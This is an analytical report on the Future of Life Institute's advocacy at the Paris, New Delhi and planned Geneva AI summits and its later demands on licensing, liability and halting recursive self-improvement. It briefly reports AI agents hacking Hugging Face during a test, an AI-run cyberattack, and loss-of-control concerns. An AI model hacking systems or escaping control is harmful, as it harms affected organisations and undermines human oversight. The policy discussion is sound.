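CSIS reported that FLI "even went as far as calling on countries not to sign", but did not quote or date the call. In its final recommendations of 6 February, FLI still thanked Macron for his leadership and wished him luck, so it probably made the call between then and the declaration's release on 11 February.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked countries not to sign the declaration, but its next newsletter, *Meet PERCEY*, did not mention this request. *Meet PERCEY* said that the summit had put national investments ahead of meaningful global governance, and described the American and British refusals to sign as another missed opportunity for cooperation. This is odd given FLI's request. FLI may have hoped that governments would hold out for a stronger text, and been disappointed when the refusals led to no further negotiation. It does not seem to have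 explained the discrepancy publicly.

Tegmark said the Paris summit had "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley. Knott quotes him as saying that the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" reached at Bletchley on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. "Completely" is a slight exaggeration, since the declaration refers politely to Bletchley, but he was right about the substance. He told the columnist Parmy Olson that the summit should at least have addressed the security concerns in the International AI Safety Report.

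Many others disliked the text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on government testing. Some critics had no particular interest in extreme risks. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, for example, thought the declaration did not adequately address existing harms or global inequality in access to computing power.

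### Did the weak text keep countries from signing?

In a statement quoted in Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Tegmark also called the declaration "appeasing words that lack substance" and said that "this weakness led countries not to sign".

FLI's complaint was much the same as Britain's. A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain also had good reason to be disappointed, because it had founded the summit series.

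But the official reason may not have been the only one. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the UK government agreed with much of the text, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, found it hard to identify what the government objected to. A government that wants a stronger text can also sign a weak one and keep asking for more, because a non-binding statement commits it to very little.

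Several observers thought Britain was following Washington. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, Storyfa's copy of a report in The Times, describes Downing Street as appearing to side with the Trump administration. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributes the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and a preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied that the decision was about the United States. Bradley had made both arguments a week earlier, when he criticised the draft's lack of content and advised Britain to consider refusing if the Americans did. The two motives are compatible, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

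Tegmark's explanation does not explain why the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. CSIS reported that the Americans objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Before Vance spoke, Transformer had predicted the refusal from similar language in the draft.

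According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times also reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it does cover the other two. If the report is accurate, the United States got its way on the point FLI cared about most and still refused to sign. It would have found a declaration with red lines and a path to legislation even harder to accept.

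Wildeford records only that the other four Bletchley countries did not sign. Tegmark's claim is therefore plausible for one country and probably wrong for the most important one. There is also no sign that FLI's call persuaded anyone, since neither the British nor the American explanations refer to it.

### The case for the French agenda

Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer. That claim was too strong even in early 2025. Bengio told AFP that proof of additional risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was steadily appearing, and France was among the countries that supported his report. Loss of control was more uncertain, and Bengio described it as a longer-term fear. Tegmark answered the science fiction charge by saying that six years earlier many people had said the same about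 AI that could master language as well as GPT-4.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, defended the change of subject more carefully. He teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and he repeated the charge from before Bletchley that existential risk was a distraction. He wanted governments to work instead on disinformation, much more capable cyberattacks, and amateurs developing biological or chemical weapons. In his view, policymakers had adopted the elastic term "AI safety" so they could work on the real risks without endorsing or dismissing fears of extinction. Dropping those fears, he argued, would let the testing institutes get on with their work. He thought the United States and Britain should have signed, because that would have confirmed that existential risk was off the agenda.

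MacCarthy and FLI disagree less about policy than his title suggests. Weapons and cyberattacks are two of FLI's five red lines, and both sides want government bodies to test advanced models. The declaration also did nothing about the dangers he considers real, since it has no measures on biological weapons or cyberattacks and gives no details of its promise on information integrity. He supported it mainly for what it left out, which is a weak reason to sign it.

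The better argument for the French agenda is that more countries took part. Fifty-seven countries, seven of them African, backed the Paris declaration, about twice as many as at Bletchley. For many governments, access to AI and its effects on work are more urgent than the behaviour of systems that a few companies in the United States and China are building. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and jobs, but they too called the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree.

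The larger group made it harder to agree on anything specific. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, they tend to end up with platitudes. Rules on frontier models work only if the countries with the most advanced AI companies accept them, and the United States did not sign the declaration. This undercuts a reply the French organisers could make, that a weak statement from many countries is a start.

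FLI tried to get around this by proposing two tracks. A smaller group could negotiate on frontier AI while everyone else, or the same governments in separate talks, worked on access and public benefits. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar case and thought a narrow focus on the security of the most advanced models would be easier for Washington to accept, because it would not require broad regulation. The drawback is that most governments would have little say over risks that FLI itself describes as global. FLI did not explain in its proposal how those governments could influence the frontier AI negotiations.

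Tegmark wanted the next summit, in India, to "reset the conversation" and lead to decisive action on controllable AI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer that summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He expected that combining extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce another diluted text, and he wanted governments to pursue safety and security through separate channels.

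## What did FLI ask of the New Delhi summit, and what has it demanded since?

FLI asked the New Delhi summit to help countries, especially poorer ones, test and govern the AI systems used within their borders. It did not ask governments to ban any kind of AI development, although it had called for a ban on superintelligence four months earlier. By September 2026, FLI's leaders wanted governments to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

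### Fitting the requests to India's themes

India organised its summit around three "sutras", or guiding principles: people, planet and progress. Bello published FLI's recommendations on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened. Aguirre and Tegmark signed the covering letter to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, two of his ministers and his scientific adviser.

The letter proposed one objective for each theme. Under "people", countries should be able to audit and govern the AI systems used on their territory. Under "planet", they should set efficiency standards and try federated computing, which spreads the work over many sites. Under "progress", Global South countries should help evaluate the most dangerous AI capabilities and have a say in international work on biosecurity and loss of control.

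Two of these restated existing FLI concerns in the host's terms. "Planet" fit less well. None of the detailed recommendations that follow the letter deals with energy, so FLI probably added the energy objective to complete the set.

Several requests concerned the programme. FLI wanted India's AI safety institute to present its model of a central hub with partner institutions, alongside institutes from other countries. It also wanted a closed briefing for senior officials on a cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the campaign and intervened only occasionally. FLI thought the briefing would show officials why existing safety measures needed global coordination and enforcement. The summit was a day away, so the organisers could hardly have added these sessions unless FLI had already suggested them privately.

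FLI expected the summit to produce an action plan for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research facility that several states would govern together. In 2023 it had asked governments to consider a safety laboratory of this kind. The new facility would give researchers computing power and advanced models. Because this access could also spread dangerous capabilities, FLI said researchers must be able to evaluate safety before they got it, and the facility must have physical and digital security that outsiders could audit. FLI also wanted the Global South to have real ownership of the facility.

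FLI mainly asked governments to build national capacity to audit AI systems, wherever the developers are based. It asked countries without a safety institute to at least name a contact point, so that they would hear about threats. It also wanted governments to support safety testing in more languages and to negotiate payment or technology in return for their countries' linguistic and cultural data. Finally, it called for research on jobs, because automating call centres could undermine some countries' plans to become rich.

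FLI proposed that emerging economies use their combined market power to demand safety documents and compliance from foreign AI companies. It suggested two joint measures: testing before deployment and a ban on AI personhood. If the law treated an AI system as a person, a company might be able to shift the blame for harm onto the system. FLI gave no example of a country planning to allow AI personhood.

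### Does safety capacity make a country more autonomous?

Bello's document calls AI safety governance and strategic autonomy "inseparable". A country that cannot test a foreign model has to rely on the developer or on another country's institute, and they may not look for the problems that matter most locally.

Speakers in New Delhi gave examples of this. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation discussed how some local languages say that a pregnant woman's waters have broken. The literal translation is "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI mission, said that developers mostly evaluate their models in English, while India has 22 official languages.

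The argument is weaker for extreme risks. FLI's example was biological weapons, but auditing the models sold at home does not protect a country from a weapon designed with a model abroad. Harm from a loss of control could also cross borders. Preventing either depends mostly on rules in the few places where companies build frontier models. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the same session that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies".

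Many governments would also struggle to do the audits. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes in the near term. For even a good audit to have much effect, the government would also need the power to make the company respond.

That is why FLI needed the proposal on market power. FLI pointed out that India alone has 900 million consumers. Aneja suggested using public procurement as leverage, which is more practical in the short run because a government can set conditions on its own purchases without first getting other countries to agree. But India was seeking a great deal of investment from AI companies at the summit, which gave it a reason not to threaten them.

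American officials were meanwhile offering another kind of autonomy, promoting exports of chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" capabilities, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country could accept that offer, learn to audit every model it bought, and still depend on American suppliers. FLI was right that testing capacity gives a government more control over the AI used in its country, but "inseparable" overstates the connection between testing and autonomy.

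### What New Delhi produced

The declaration attracted many more countries than the one in Paris. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Early reports gave 86 countries, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations, probably because some endorsed it late. The embassy's list includes five of the six Bletchley countries that had stayed out of the Paris declaration, among them the United States and Britain, but not Turkey, the sixth.

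The text was easy to endorse. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mostly "takes note" of platforms, principles and playbooks. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. Its section on trust recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". It also mentions a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries can adapt, which could help a little with the testing FLI wanted. A passage in favour of energy-efficient AI also partly matches FLI's requests, though FLI had raised that subject only in its letter.

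Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, was more sympathetic to the summit's agenda than FLI's priorities suggest FLI would be. Its *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes the focus on inclusion and development as a challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier summits. But it too reports doubts among experts that the meeting and its declaration could change the course of international AI governance.

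Companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. Singh summarised the two commitments as sharing data on how people use AI and developing benchmarks for performance in different languages. The second is close to FLI's request for multilingual safety testing, though a model can perform well in Hindi and still be dangerous. The companies had promised at Seoul to set limits on risk, but neither New Delhi commitment does so.

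The three outcomes FLI had expected fared differently. There seems to be no public action plan for a CERN for AI, and the declaration does not mention one. It instead takes note of a voluntary network of scientific institutions that would connect existing laboratories.

The Global South network did launch, on 20 February, as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are research and civil society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras, an Indian technical university. They announced five projects, on multilingual benchmarks, gender-related harms, public procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems. None is mainly about loss of control or weapons, the extreme risks that FLI wanted countries to evaluate together. The network later announced a Global South AI Safety Report in Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), with a first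 edition planned before the 2027 summit. FLI knew about the network before New Delhi and named its leader in the recommendations, so the launch is not a sign of FLI's influence.

Third, FLI expected India to launch more than 200 specialised models and roughly double its AI infrastructure commitments, from $70 billion to $140 billion. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. That total measures pledged rather than actual spending, and it does not show how many of the models were launched.

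FLI asked for more frequent summits but did not get them. At New Delhi, Switzerland announced that it would host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). The 16-month gap before the Geneva summit will be the longest so far.

Tallinn is the only FLI leader known to have spoken in New Delhi. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a discussion, apparently his session, of how developing economies could influence AI safety by acting together. This idea was close to FLI's argument about market power. There is no clear public record that Bello, Tegmark or Aguirre attended.

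FLI does not seem to have published a formal reaction to the results either. Its summits page lists its recommendations without assessing what followed, and no comment on the outcome by Tegmark, Aguirre or Bello has been found. FLI had told countries to reject the Paris declaration, but that does not establish what it thought of this one.

### The missing demand on superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published an open letter on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The letter called for a prohibition on developing such systems until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right. FLI published a poll alongside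 the letter. In FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Aguirre complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed.

The New Delhi paper does not contain the word "superintelligence". It mentions that many companies want to automate AI research, and that this raises "profound questions about human oversight and control", but it makes no recommendation about such automation. The only thing it proposes to outlaw is AI personhood.

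FLI has not explained the difference. Bello may have judged that India would ignore a paper that asked for a prohibition, or that most of the governments present could do little to enforce one. FLI may also have preferred to make its boldest demands in public campaigns and limit its advice to hosts to what they might accept. Bello's statement and Tegmark's interviews at Seoul showed a similar contrast. In March 2026, weeks after New Delhi, FLI joined unions, religious groups and other campaigners in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI.

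A division of labour between diplomats and campaigners does not explain everything, though. Aguirre and Tegmark signed the letter to Modi themselves, and in 2023 FLI had sent the British government very demanding proposals. Whatever the reason, the New Delhi paper did not indicate that FLI wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

### The demands of September 2026

FLI was much more direct during the UN General Assembly in September. That summer, AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. On 21 September a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and two days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council.

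Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the attention and set out four things that every country should do immediately:

- require a licence before companies develop or release AI systems, with a guarantee that the systems are safe and controllable;
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement;
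- exclude companies from the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Licensing was part of FLI's proposals for Bletchley but was missing from its papers for the next three summits. Market exclusion is a stricter version of the New Delhi proposal, since a country would now shut a company out instead of joining others to demand documents from it. It is the most important demand for most countries because they have no frontier developers to license and can only control whether a company sells to them.

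The guarantee is the weakest part. Developers cannot yet provide one for highly capable systems, just as they cannot yet provide the formal proofs in FLI's 2023 policy, so a rule applied literally would ban those systems. Aguirre may want that, but the word "licensing" makes it sound more modest.

Brakel's statement came four days later, in response to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway had launched on 21 September. The leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. This institution would be much like the agency FLI had proposed in 2023, though the call did not commit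 anyone to creating it.

In his statement, Aguirre attributed the call to 22 countries. The launch list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. It does not include the United States, China or any of the four governments that had led a summit (Britain, South Korea, France and India). That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

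In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) said heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies could not manage the risks alone. He said the proposed institution was an excellent first step, as was an offer by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to accept on-site inspectors. He warned governments against giving the companies a "liability shield" in return. If inspection protected a company from lawsuits, it could leave victims worse off than before.

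Aguirre wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, while Brakel wanted countries to press companies to limit its use until research had made it safe. Brakel also asked for investment in hardware verification, technology that could let outsiders check what AI chips are doing. The United States and China would need something like it to trust an agreement, since neither would want to hold back based only on the other's word.

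On 9 November six governments, ten companies and several civil society groups signed another text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, which the Paris summit's declaration had left out. France signed this time. FLI is not on the published list of signatories, but the list remains open and FLI's absence does not show that it refused to sign.

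Nine days later Tegmark and Aguirre criticized one of the signatories, Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that both signed a statement against the company's political influence and its pursuit of self-improving AI. Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop at once and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. FLI pointed to the company's stock market filing, which disclosed that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90 percent of its own code. The filing also warned that AI might "imminently" bring dramatically faster progress. That warning is better evidence for FLI's concern than the code figure, which alone does not show that Claude can improve itself without people.

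### Geneva

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is back in the official aims, but they do not include binding rules or a halt to any kind of development.

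The Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, who directed CERN from 2016 to 2025, to coordinate the preparations. She would be an obvious person to revive the idea of a CERN for AI, though the Swiss announcements do not propose one. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or political results.

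Civil society groups can take part in the "Road to Geneva" preparatory events. An early consultation had drawn 55 written submissions by April 2026, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). The organisers did not attribute comments to named participants, so it is unclear whether FLI contributed.

FLI does not appear to have published any recommendations for Geneva yet. Its interim paper for Paris came out only eleven weeks before that summit, and on the same schedule, a first paper for Geneva would appear in April 2027.
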